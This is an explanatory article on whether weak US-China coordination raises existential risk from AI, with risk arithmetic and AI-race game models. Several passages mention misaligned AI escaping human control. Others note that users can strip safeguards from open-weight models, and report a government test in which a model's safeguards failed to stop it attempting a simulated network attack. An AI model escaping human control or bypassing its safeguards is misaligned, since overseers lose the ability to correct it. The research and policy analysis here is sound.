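# Lack of coordination between China and the West on AI as an existential risk factor

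## What the claim says and who has to coordinate

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they do so as rivals, with little cooperation. Some people who study threats to humanity's survival argue that poor coordination on AI between Chinese and Western governments, laboratories and researchers makes an existential catastrophe more likely, whether or not it could cause one by itself.

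An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. An existential risk factor is something that raises the probability of such a catastrophe, and an existential security factor lowers it. This definition of a risk factor comes from the philosopher Toby Ord and is used on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A risk factor can be harmless alone, like a dry summer that starts no fires but makes a dropped match more dangerous.

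An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Many researchers fear that a capable enough misaligned system could escape human control. Bad relations between the United States and China do not make a system misaligned, but they may keep a laboratory in Hangzhou from learning about a failure that a laboratory in San Francisco saw a month earlier, or persuade both that they have no time for another round of tests.

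Coordination means that each side adjusts its actions to the other's. It can range from a phone call about an accident to a treaty with inspectors, and the two sides need not like each other or stop competing. The claim concerns only coordination that makes AI safer, since two governments could also coordinate to cover something up. One can call the absence of such coordination a risk factor or its presence a security factor, depending on whether the baseline is a world with or without it. Any numerical estimate has to specify that baseline first.

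### Where the claim came from

The claim goes back to a 2018 career-advice article, Todd and Tse's *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems*. It proposed "China specialists" as a priority career path for readers of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers. 80,000 Hours' current version, partly revised and retitled *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, argues mostly from China's global importance. China is a nuclear power and North Korea's largest trading partner, has almost a fifth of the people a pandemic could infect, and is one of the few countries that will shape advanced AI. The article adds that few Westerners know much about China, and concludes that none of these problems will be easy to solve without better coordination between Western groups and their Chinese equivalents.

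The proposed remedy was small. It called for at least ten people in the effective altruism community with three or more years of study or residence, and no campaign to win converts in China, where a bad first impression might be impossible to undo. This is a persuasive argument for learning Chinese but an incomplete one about existential risk, because it shows that coordination would be useful but not how a lack of it makes a catastrophe more likely.

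In a 2019 talk, Brian Tse, then a policy affiliate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, named three kinds of AI risk on which China and the West could work together: accidents, misuse, and a race in which each developer drops precautions to stay ahead. Tse illustrated the race with a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. In Tse's account, the car's sensors had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared its oversensitivity would make them look bad beside their competitors. Tse also stressed that governments were not the only ones who could coordinate, and thought that laboratories and academics were more willing partners.

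80,000 Hours made a fuller argument in *China-related AI safety and governance paths* (2022), a career review it has kept updating. The current version, *China-related AI safety and governance*, treats reducing existential risk from AI as a global public good, like repairing the ozone layer. If one country slows down to make its AI safer, everyone benefits but that country alone bears the burden, so each country will do less than would be best for all of them. The rewards of being first make this worse. A developer who expects a rival to get there first has a reason to cut corners, and the rival can reason the same way.

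According to the 80,000 Hours review, a person's work on coordination can matter only if they are in the right place when decisions are made and judge them well, the stakes of AI are high, and the coordination problem is solvable but would not resolve on its own. 80,000 Hours thinks it somewhat unlikely that all of these conditions hold, and expects the typical person on this path to have little impact. It also warns that a compromise between the two countries that looks helpful could make harmful uses of AI easier. The review gave a rough estimate of 100 people working full-time on China-Western coordination on AI safety in 2021.

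Later statements of the claim rely on these earlier pieces. *Great Power Coordination* (McMahon-Cole, 2022), a research profile for students choosing a thesis topic, extends the argument to India and Russia, but it still cites both 80,000 Hours pieces and features Tse's talk. The early literature amounts to plausible but mostly untested reasoning by one small group, and it contains no estimate of the effect's size.

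### Two claims that resemble it

This claim differs from the claim that war between great powers is dangerous, though people often confuse the two. The confusion is understandable, because both McMahon-Cole and 80,000 Hours bring up power transition theory, which holds that conflict becomes more likely when a rising country approaches the strength of the dominant one, especially if the rising country dislikes the existing order. (80,000 Hours adds that scholars dispute both the theory and its application to China.) Even if everyone knew that the United States and China would never fight, a Chinese company could still publish a model with a dangerous ability that an American company had discovered and kept to itself, and two companies could still push each other to move faster than is safe. The two claims overlap because poor coordination can also make war more likely, through a misread accident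 or a fear of falling behind.

The claim also differs from the claim that China is dangerous. Coordination involves both sides, and it can fail through the fault of either or neither. Even if every laboratory in Beijing were as careful as the best in California, too few warnings and too much suspicion could still do damage. Someone may believe both claims, but they imply different policies. If China is the danger, the natural remedy is to win the AI race, whereas if the danger is a lack of coordination, winning helps only once the lead is so long that the other side's actions no longer matter.

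### A ladder of coordination

The five forms of coordination below are ordered by how much each side has to give up, from least to most. Several of the examples are Tse's.

1. Exchanging warnings. After a computer worm attacked a large American company in 1989, security specialists founded FIRST, an international body through which organisations tell one another about such incidents. It has American and Chinese members. The incident channel, a direct US-China line for warnings about AI that the two governments agreed on in September 2026, belongs on this rung.
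2. Sharing safety methods. The American and Chinese governments both paid for a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing, where the two sides exchange technical information and work on preventing accidents. In AI, a team from Tsinghua University entered a Google Brain competition on images doctored to fool image-recognition software, and won both the attacking and the defending track.
3. Parallel restraint. Each side holds back by its own decision and watches whether the other does too. China promised in 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United States has made no matching promise, so this is only half an example. An AI version would be laboratories in both countries following the same norms about which models are too risky to publish.
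4. Written agreement. A 1995 protocol forbids laser weapons designed to blind people. Both countries have joined it, and it provides for no inspections.
5. Verified agreement. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, international inspectors visit chemical plants in both countries. For AI, Tse asked how anyone could specify, let alone verify, that a rival had not used a certain technology, and left the question open.

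The two sides can succeed at one level of coordination while failing at another, and they need not reach the levels in order. A government can take a call about an accident while it tightens its export controls, the legal limits on selling chips and other technology abroad. Researchers can share test methods while their governments sign nothing. So it is hardly ever accurate to say simply that the two countries "do not cooperate on AI", and a new agreement at one level is little evidence about the others. The levels also address different dangers. Warnings help prevent accidents from being misread, but they do almost nothing about a race. That would require both sides to hold back, and each to be able to believe that the other was doing so.

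### Who has to coordinate

The two governments control the flow of computing power. Washington restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, while Beijing decides which chips to let in. Egypt Independent reported in June 2026 that President Trump had approved exports of Nvidia's H200, a chip two generations behind the newest, but that China had not yet allowed the imports. Beijing also regulates its own developers. Since 2023 it has required companies offering generative AI to undergo security assessments and file their algorithms with the authorities. A governance framework that China issued in 2025 lists loss of human control among the serious threats from AI, but it is unclear how strictly officials would apply the framework to a laboratory in a hurry.

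The laboratories decide what to train, how long to test it, whom to tell about failures and what to release. The main American developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their nearest Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. American companies have far more computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

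Most Chinese laboratories release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter because the developer has published the trained parameters, or weights. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, counted over 100,000 models that developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. The leading American companies mostly keep their best weights private. This difference matters a good deal for coordination because a company can withdraw or patch a private model but cannot recall a published one, and users can strip out a published model's safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute sees a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in the growing cyber abilities of open models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

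That institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are among several government bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. Such institutes control measurement, and China has so far been outside their joint work. In July 2026, for example, they tested Moonshot's model Kimi K3 together and published the results before the company released the weights. China's nearest equivalents are more scattered. They include the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which publishes safety research on frontier systems, and the China AI Development and Safety Association, which a group of leading institutions set up in 2024.

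Other governments have narrower kinds of influence. Britain has its AI Security Institute and the headquarters of Google DeepMind. The European Union's AI Act sets rules for companies that sell in its market, which few want to lose. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial seller of the lithography machines that print the most advanced of them, and Japanese firms supply much of the other equipment and many of the chemicals. American export controls therefore need the cooperation of the Taiwanese, Dutch and Japanese governments to work well, as would any US-China agreement that relied on counting chips.

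### How far apart the two sides are

If one side were ten years ahead, it could settle most questions about advanced AI without the other. In 2019 Tse could say that China was "nowhere near" the United States in overall AI capabilities. Nobody who follows the subject would say so now, though estimates of the gap from late 2026 vary a good deal.

| Source | Date | Estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|
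| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, in China Daily | October 2026 | two to three months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | October 2026 | about 3% in performance, down from 9% in May |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | may grow to as much as nine months |
| EconoTimes | December 2026 | best Chinese open-weight model 11 to 12 index points behind the leading closed models |

The small figures come from China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newspaper is state-owned, but the report also quotes Chinese experts on their country's weaknesses in demanding reasoning and high-end chips. The nine-month figure comes from Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, who blames export controls, the state of China's own chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Moonshot's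 Kimi K3.1 Pro can be cited as evidence for either a small gap or a large one. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index when it appeared in October. By early December it was well behind the leaders on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), although on another measure it had needed only 93 days to match an earlier American model.

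Percentages make the side that is behind look closer than it is. Most of these indexes have no natural zero, so a few per cent may represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year. Gaps measured in months are easier to interpret and have a longer record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in data running to early 2026 that every frontier model since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI's own tests in April 2026 put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

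On the abilities that worry security officials most, the gap looks larger than the general rankings suggest. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

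China's best public models probably trail America's by three to nine months, and by more in cyberattack capability. The chip shortage may widen the gap in 2027. These comparisons all leave out unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger. But even if it were a year, both countries' choices would still matter. If an American lab judges a model too dangerous to release, a Chinese lab will probably be able to build a comparable one before long and, if current practice continues, may well publish the weights.

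## How to measure what missing coordination adds to the risk

To find out how much a missing thing adds to a danger, one compares two worlds that differ only in whether they have it. For coordination on AI the measure is a subtraction:

**risk added = P(catastrophe without coordination) − P(catastrophe with coordination)**

P means probability, and both probabilities must cover the same period, usually a century. If they are 10% and 8%, missing coordination adds two percentage points to the risk.

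The formula should measure how the probability of existential catastrophe would change if someone changed the level of coordination and left everything else as it was at that moment. Comparing cooperative worlds with uncooperative ones does not measure this, because worlds in which Washington and Beijing cooperate on AI are probably also worlds in which they trust each other more, and those would be safer anyway. Probabilities alone cannot separate the two effects because they don't show which way causation runs. *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* points out that if a factor makes a catastrophe more likely, then news of the catastrophe also makes it more likely that the factor was present, and that the two statements are mathematically equivalent. The post suggests on these grounds that existential risks and risk factors may hardly differ. A reply to it, drawing on Judea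 Pearl's work on causation, argues that the difference lies in what somebody can manipulate, which is the reading needed here.

### Ord's figure for great-power war

*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. One can divide that total by cause, such as pandemics, AI and nuclear war. What Ord calls a risk factor can raise the risk from several of these causes. The idea comes from public health, where researchers count deaths from each disease but also estimate how much illness would disappear if nobody smoked.

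Ord's main example is war between great powers. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview about the book, Ord imagined a button that would remove any chance of such a war for a century. Ord thought pressing it would remove about a tenth of all existential risk, because countries would cooperate more on other dangers and build fewer weapons. A tenth of Ord's total estimate of one in six is one in 60, or about 1.7 percentage points. Ord estimated the risk from all natural causes, including asteroids and volcanoes, at around one in 10,000 per century, so working on relations between China and America may do more for human survival than tracking asteroids.

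The tenth is a personal judgment, and it does not transfer directly to coordination on AI. Part of it already comes from a lack of coordination, but on pandemics and weapons as well as AI. Even an excellent agreement on AI might do little to reduce the chance of a war over Taiwan.

Ord also argues that a risk factor does most of its harm by making a large danger somewhat worse. He put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI this century at 10%, based on a 50% chance that humanity builds something more intelligent than itself and a 20% chance that humanity then fails to stay in charge. Coordination would mainly reduce the second number. If it lowered 20% to 18%, the total risk would fall from 10% to 9%, a reduction about a hundred times as large as all the natural risks combined.

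Ord was more doubtful about scenarios that require two disasters to coincide. If two independent events each have a one in 100 chance of happening, the chance of both happening is only one in 10,000. Such scenarios therefore need something that makes the two disasters likely to happen together. Bad relations between great powers could do that because they affect many dangers at once, but analysts have to show this for each case.

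### Clare's model and what it leaves out

Stephen Clare studied great-power conflict at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors. In 2022 he divided the effect of such conflict into separate pathways and quantified most of them. Counting the United States, China, India and Russia as great powers, Clare estimated a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between any of them by 2100 and a 10% chance of one deadlier than the Second World War. The pathways fall into three classes.

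1. *Tension without war.* Hostile governments find it harder to cooperate against other dangers, and they compete to develop new weapons. Clare also saw effects in the opposite direction: countries that go their own way are less likely to all make the same mistake, and frightened ones invest in defences too.
2. *War as the direct cause.* The war escalates until nuclear weapons, or weapons that nobody has invented yet, destroy humanity or its prospects.
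3. *War combined with another danger.* A victorious tyranny might make itself permanent, or a second disaster might strike the weakened survivors. Clare put each of these at about one in 10,000 even if a war occurred. For the tyranny this came from a 1% chance of a worldwide totalitarian takeover and a 1% chance that it would last for ever.

The total was between 1% and 2% by 2100, and over 99% of it came from future weapons. Clare calculated their contribution by multiplying three probabilities, once for a century with a great-power war and once for a century without one.

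| Step | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents transformative new weapons | over 50% | over 50% |
| Someone deploys them | 5% to 30% | 30% to 70% |
| Deployment leads to existential catastrophe | 0.1% to 15% | 0.5% to 25% |

The peacetime risk has to be subtracted here too. Illustrative values from within these ranges are 60%, 50% and 10% with a war and 60%, 15% and 5% without, which multiply to a risk of 3% in a century with a war and 0.45% in a peaceful one. If the chance of war is 35%, catastrophes in worlds with a war contribute 1.05 percentage points of risk. Abolishing war would reduce the risk by only about 0.9 points, because some of those worlds would have suffered a catastrophe even without the war.

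Clare expected some of the inputs to change by a factor of ten with more research. Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model, rightly pointing out that it had no feedback loops, such as new weapons raising tension, which then speeds up work on more weapons. It also omits rogue states and regional quarrels that draw in the great powers. The most serious gap for the claim about AI coordination is in the first class, tension without war, which Clare was too unsure about to give a number. Most of what people fear from poor coordination on AI belongs in that class, such as withheld warnings, skipped tests and racing. Clare noticed that the total agreed well with Ord's one in 60, but this is weaker support than it seems because only Ord's figure includes the benefits of cooperation.

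Clare's later *Great power conflict*, written for 80,000 Hours, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe directly due to war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The range draws on two rough methods. The first extrapolates from past wars. A statistical model by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller implies that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction, so 50 wars in a century would give 1.5%, which Clare thought too high. The second assigns a risk of 0.005% each to nuclear weapons, biological weapons, AI, other future weapons and conventional fighting, for a total of 0.025%. Clare settled on 0.025% to 1% for an extinction-level war, then doubled both ends to allow for wars that leave survivors but ruin the long-term future.

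The top of the range is 40 times the bottom. The estimate also excludes the harm war could do by breaking down international coordination, for example by making it more likely that somebody unintentionally deploys a catastrophically dangerous AI system. So neither of Clare's estimates measures how much missing coordination adds to the risk. They help with one component, the chance that a war itself is the catastrophe, but only if one can say how much coordination on AI would reduce that chance.

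### A worked example with invented numbers

All the figures below are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose that coordination affects three dangers over some fixed period.

| Danger | Without coordination | With coordination |
|---|---|---|
| AI accident | 6% | 4% |
| War | 1% | 0.6% |
| Misuse of AI | 2% | 1.5% |
| Any of the three | 8.8% | 6.0% |

The bottom row is slightly less than the sum of the others because adding them would double-count cases where more than one danger leads to catastrophe. Multiplying the chances of surviving each danger gives the chance of surviving all of them. Without coordination that is 0.94 × 0.99 × 0.98, or 91.2%, which leaves an 8.8% chance of catastrophe. With coordination it is 0.96 × 0.994 × 0.985, or 94.0%, which leaves 6.0%. Missing coordination therefore adds 2.8 percentage points to the risk.

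The 2.8 points are the gain if coordination succeeds. If the chance of achieving it is 30%, the expected gain is 0.3 × 2.8, or about 0.8 points. This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which is doubtful if one side slows down while the other only pretends to. The gain from a particular effort depends on how much it raises the chance of success. If a new programme of talks raised governments' chance from 25% to 30%, its expected gain would be 0.05 × 2.8, or 0.14 points.

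### Factors that overlap

Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 4% chance of happening, and can happen only if a laboratory rushes its tests *and* nobody warns it about a fault that a rival has already found. Preventing either failure would eliminate all four percentage points of risk, so adding the two contributions together gives eight points, twice the actual risk.

In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord answered that the shares of risk attributed to different factors do not have to add up to the total. Each figure is the effect of removing one factor while leaving all the others in place. Adding 2.8 points for missing coordination to Ord's 1.7 for great-power war, for instance, would count the danger of war twice.

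The Shapley value, a method from game theory, gives shares that do add up. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. In the example, the rush and the missing warning would get two points each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks carried out with AI, using logarithms because the factors multiply, and finds that no single main factor clearly drives the total. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility for a harm that has already happened. Ideally, this would be based on how the same case would have turned out with both factors, either one or neither. Nobody can observe all four outcomes, so the paper averages over the possible types of case. This approach is more promising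 for medicine, where there are many patients, than for human extinction.

These methods are good for dividing blame, but a government deciding whether to set up a warning system needs the plain subtraction. If the laboratories will rush regardless, the system lowers the risk by all four points.

Interactions between pathways are harder to account for. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) multiplies four terms to model how smaller wars could draw in the great powers: how often such wars occur, how often great powers back opposite sides, how often the fighting escalates, and how often nobody manages to calm it down. Coordination would matter most in the last term. The paper does not model these interactions, and warns that its total could be too low if pathways reinforce each other, or too high if pathways with a common cause are double counted. The invented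 example has the same weakness, since it treats accidents and war as independent although an AI accident could start a war. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) suggests that rivalry over AI could itself inhibit international coordination, in AI and outside it, so poor coordination may partly result from the race as well as worsen it.

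### Which coordination, and compared with what

The 2.8-point gain depends on what "with coordination" means. The invented figures suit an ambitious form of coordination, such as a verified agreement on how carefully laboratories test their models. If the two governments instead set up only a hotline for warnings about AI incidents, it might lower the accident risk from 6% to 5.8% and the war risk from 1% to 0.7%, but leave the misuse risk unchanged. The total risk would then fall from 8.8% to 8.3%, about a sixth of the earlier gain. But if the hotline has a 90% chance of success, its expected gain is about 0.4 points, half that of the ambitious agreement.

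The subtraction also needs a clearly defined baseline, which is the world without further coordination. The two governments have already agreed on the incident channel, so a calculation made now should include it in that baseline, to the extent that it works. Otherwise the estimated benefit of the next agreement will include risk reduction that the channel already provides.

This objection is right, so one should calculate a separate figure for each proposal, naming the agreement, the parties and the starting date, rather than asking about coordination in general. Ord also warned that the concept of a risk factor is dangerous. Almost everything worthwhile affects existential risk a little, so people may use the concept to justify whatever they already wanted to work on. A goal as broad as "better US-China relations" is easy to misuse in this way.

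An analyst who names the agreement also has to estimate whether anyone can achieve it. *A critique of The Precipice* faults Ord for hardly estimating how easy each risk is to reduce. The 30% in the example is an estimate of this kind. On great-power war, 80,000 Hours guesses that lowering the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least ten times harder than lowering a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. A narrow agreement on AI may be easier to achieve than general peace, but that guess is a reason not to assume a high chance of success.

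### Inputs that come from judgment

There is no record of past existential catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. *A critique of The Precipice* argues that experts are often worse forecasters than simple rules, and that there is no evidence of useful forecasts more than about five years ahead. Its four authors could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none. Ord's book called a great-power war this decade "almost unthinkable", a judgment that events have already undermined. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a 2024 talk, Ord quoted the passage and said that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers substantially closer to nuclear war. Ord judged that nuclear risk had risen, that racing had made AI more dangerous while better governance had made it less so, and that none of the book's rounded estimates had changed much.

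According to a caveat quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Ord's numbers are meant to show "the right order of magnitude". That is precise enough to rank AI above asteroids, but not to establish a difference between 8.8% and 6.0%, because an error much smaller than a factor of ten in either figure could account for the whole difference.

It helps to estimate the change in risk directly and see which input it depends on. In the invented example, the fall in accident risk from 6% to 4% alone accounts for about 1.9 of the 2.8 points. If coordination cut accident risk only to 5.5%, the total gain would shrink to 1.3 points. So two people who disagree about the total can leave war and misuse aside at first and investigate whether an agreement would make laboratories more careful. They may also agree on the direction of an effect long before they agree on its size.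 Kempkey and colleagues make this distinction in their own work. When they call an increase "highly likely", they mean that the quantity probably rises, though not necessarily by much.

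## How competition can reduce the care taken with advanced AI

A developer that spends another month on tests, or holds back a model that behaves oddly, gives its rivals time to catch up. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the "risk amplifiers" that make every kind of danger from AI more likely and more severe, which is close to what Ord calls a risk factor. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect a race to leave less time for work on misalignment, draw money away from safety research and encourage secrecy.

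All this is plausible, but whether a developer gains by rushing depends on what it believes about winning the race, losing it, and the danger of AI. A change in one of these beliefs can reverse the answer.

### Two small games

Suppose one American and one Chinese developer each choose between taking care and rushing. Coming first with a system that works safely is worth 10 to a developer, coming second to such a system is worth 2, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. All the numbers are invented. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one rushes, it comes first. A careful winner never causes a disaster, but a winner that rushed causes one with probability p.

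If both developers believe that p is 20%, their expected payoffs are as follows, with the American's first in each pair.

| | Chinese developer takes care | Chinese developer rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **American takes care** | 6, 6 | 1.6, 8 |
| **American rushes** | 8, 1.6 | 4.8, 4.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The American developer does better by rushing, whether the Chinese developer takes care (8 instead of 6) or rushes (4.8 instead of 1.6). The Chinese developer faces the same choice, so both rush and get 4.8, although each would have got 6 if both had taken care. A promise to take care would not help by itself, because each would still gain by breaking it.

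Now suppose both believe that p is 60%.

| | Chinese developer takes care | Chinese developer rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **American takes care** | 6, 6 | 0.8, 4 |
| **American rushes** | 4, 0.8 | 2.4, 2.4 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Each developer now prefers to take care if the other does (6 against 4), but still prefers to rush if the other rushes (2.4 against 0.8). The game has two stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

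The tables differ only in the belief about unsafe wins. Rushing against a careful rival is worthwhile as long as 10 × (1 − p) is more than 6, or p is below 40%. When p is 100%, an unsafe win is worthless, so rushing gains nothing whatever the rival does.

Evidence of danger can partly substitute for a treaty if both sides accept it, so exchanging warnings about accidents could slow a race. But one optimistic developer is enough to prevent this. If the American developer believes the risk of disaster is 60% and the Chinese developer believes it is 20%, the Chinese developer will rush anyway, and the American, expecting this, will rush too. Rendall and colleagues have a similar worry, the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious developer decides the outcome for everybody.

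The two games also require different kinds of coordination. In a stag hunt, talks and published test results may be enough, because each side only needs reassurance that the other will cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, the sides have to change the payoffs, for instance with penalties and a way to detect cheating.

### A model in which teams choose how careful to be

Real developers have more than two options. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which each team chooses how much care to take.

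1. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

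Skill mostly decides the race if µ is large, but a team can gain a lot by cutting corners if µ is small. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 start at complete safety, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team gives up a percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises by about a point, a gain of 0.01. It also adds a 1% chance of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. So it reduces its safety, and the other team reasons the same way. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable because more wins end in disaster. When safety (s) reaches 0.5, another one-point cut would gain only 0.01 × 0.5, which equals the loss, so both teams stop. The chance of disaster is then 50%. With n teams, the formula for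 this case is s = µ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

How much safety a team chooses depends on what it knows about its rivals. If each team knows only its own capability, a team in this example sets its safety at half that capability. A strong team with c = 0.8 chooses 0.4, while a weak one with c = 0.2 chooses 0.1 because it has little chance of winning without taking more risk. If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. A leader at 0.8 with a rival at 0.6 can set its safety no higher than 0.2 without risking its lead, which leaves an 80% chance that it causes a disaster. If the rival were at 0.1, the leader could set its safety at 0.7.

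Averaging over all possible capabilities, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Same, but µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity always makes this race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They were surprised to find that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge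 depends on the case (see the second and fourth rows).

The percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure µ or e for AI. In the model, teams choose only once and the best score always wins. This model and the two later ones below leave out enmity above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed. Such enmity is conceivable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could reason the same way about AI.

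### Uncertainty about the race and the rival

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. They add a parameter m, the decisiveness of the race, which measures how strongly a lead in performance affects the chance of winning. Their formula gives a state with a lead of 0.2 a 55% chance of winning when m = 1, and an 88% chance when m = 10. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to improve a state's chances, so states take more care. Risk therefore generally rises with decisiveness.

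This also explains when it is dangerous for rivals to know each other's capabilities. If they learn that they are close, both cut corners to win, but the weaker one has little reason to gamble if they learn that they are far apart. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below 6, and more dangerous when m is above 6.

Cases from the Cold War illustrate the model. In the late 1950s Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States went on to build over 1,000 by 1965. Accurate information might have prevented some of this build-up, but it can also speed up a race. Sputnik was a public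 demonstration by a close rival, and it turned a slow American satellite programme into a hurried one. These cases show that the mechanisms are possible, but they are a weak test of the model because they were chosen to fit it. The missile race still fits imperfectly, because its main danger was the size of the arsenals rather than careless engineering.

Two further results are relevant to AI. If the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, everyone takes less care, because each state bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This condition seems realistic for AI, since a laboratory in second place can still lose control of a system. And if autocracies mind disasters less than democracies do, a democracy will take less care when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. The evidence for that premise comes mainly from the care democracies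 take to limit casualties in war. The premise is doubtful for China, which already requires security assessments of generative AI.

Analysts disagree about how decisive a lead in AI would be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", according to which AI will eventually do AI research itself, and even a small lead at that point will keep growing until nobody can catch up. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites market evidence that leads can be small and brief: the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025, and Chinese models came within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

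Both could be right about different periods. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb became more decisive as it went on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published their results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly when they would have a bomb, and secrecy and haste increased. If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities helps now and may become dangerous later. Openness about accidents is less likely to become dangerous, because a laboratory can often describe a failure without revealing how strong its best model is.

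### When better safety methods lead to more risk

Safety research that makes a rushed system less likely to cause a disaster may also make rushing more attractive, as the two payoff tables show. Suppose p is 60% and each developer trusts the other to take care, so neither rushes and the risk is zero. If researchers then find a method that cuts p to 20%, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, both developers rush, and the risk rises to 20%. But if the developers had distrusted each other and already been rushing, the same method would have cut the risk from 60% to 20%.

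*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds this effect, which it calls risk compensation, in a fuller model where two states decide whether to deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. When neither state is deploying the riskiest versions, making those versions safer weakens the states' restraint, so it does less good than expected and can even increase the total risk. Safer methods do help when states are already deploying those versions, because there is no restraint left to weaken.

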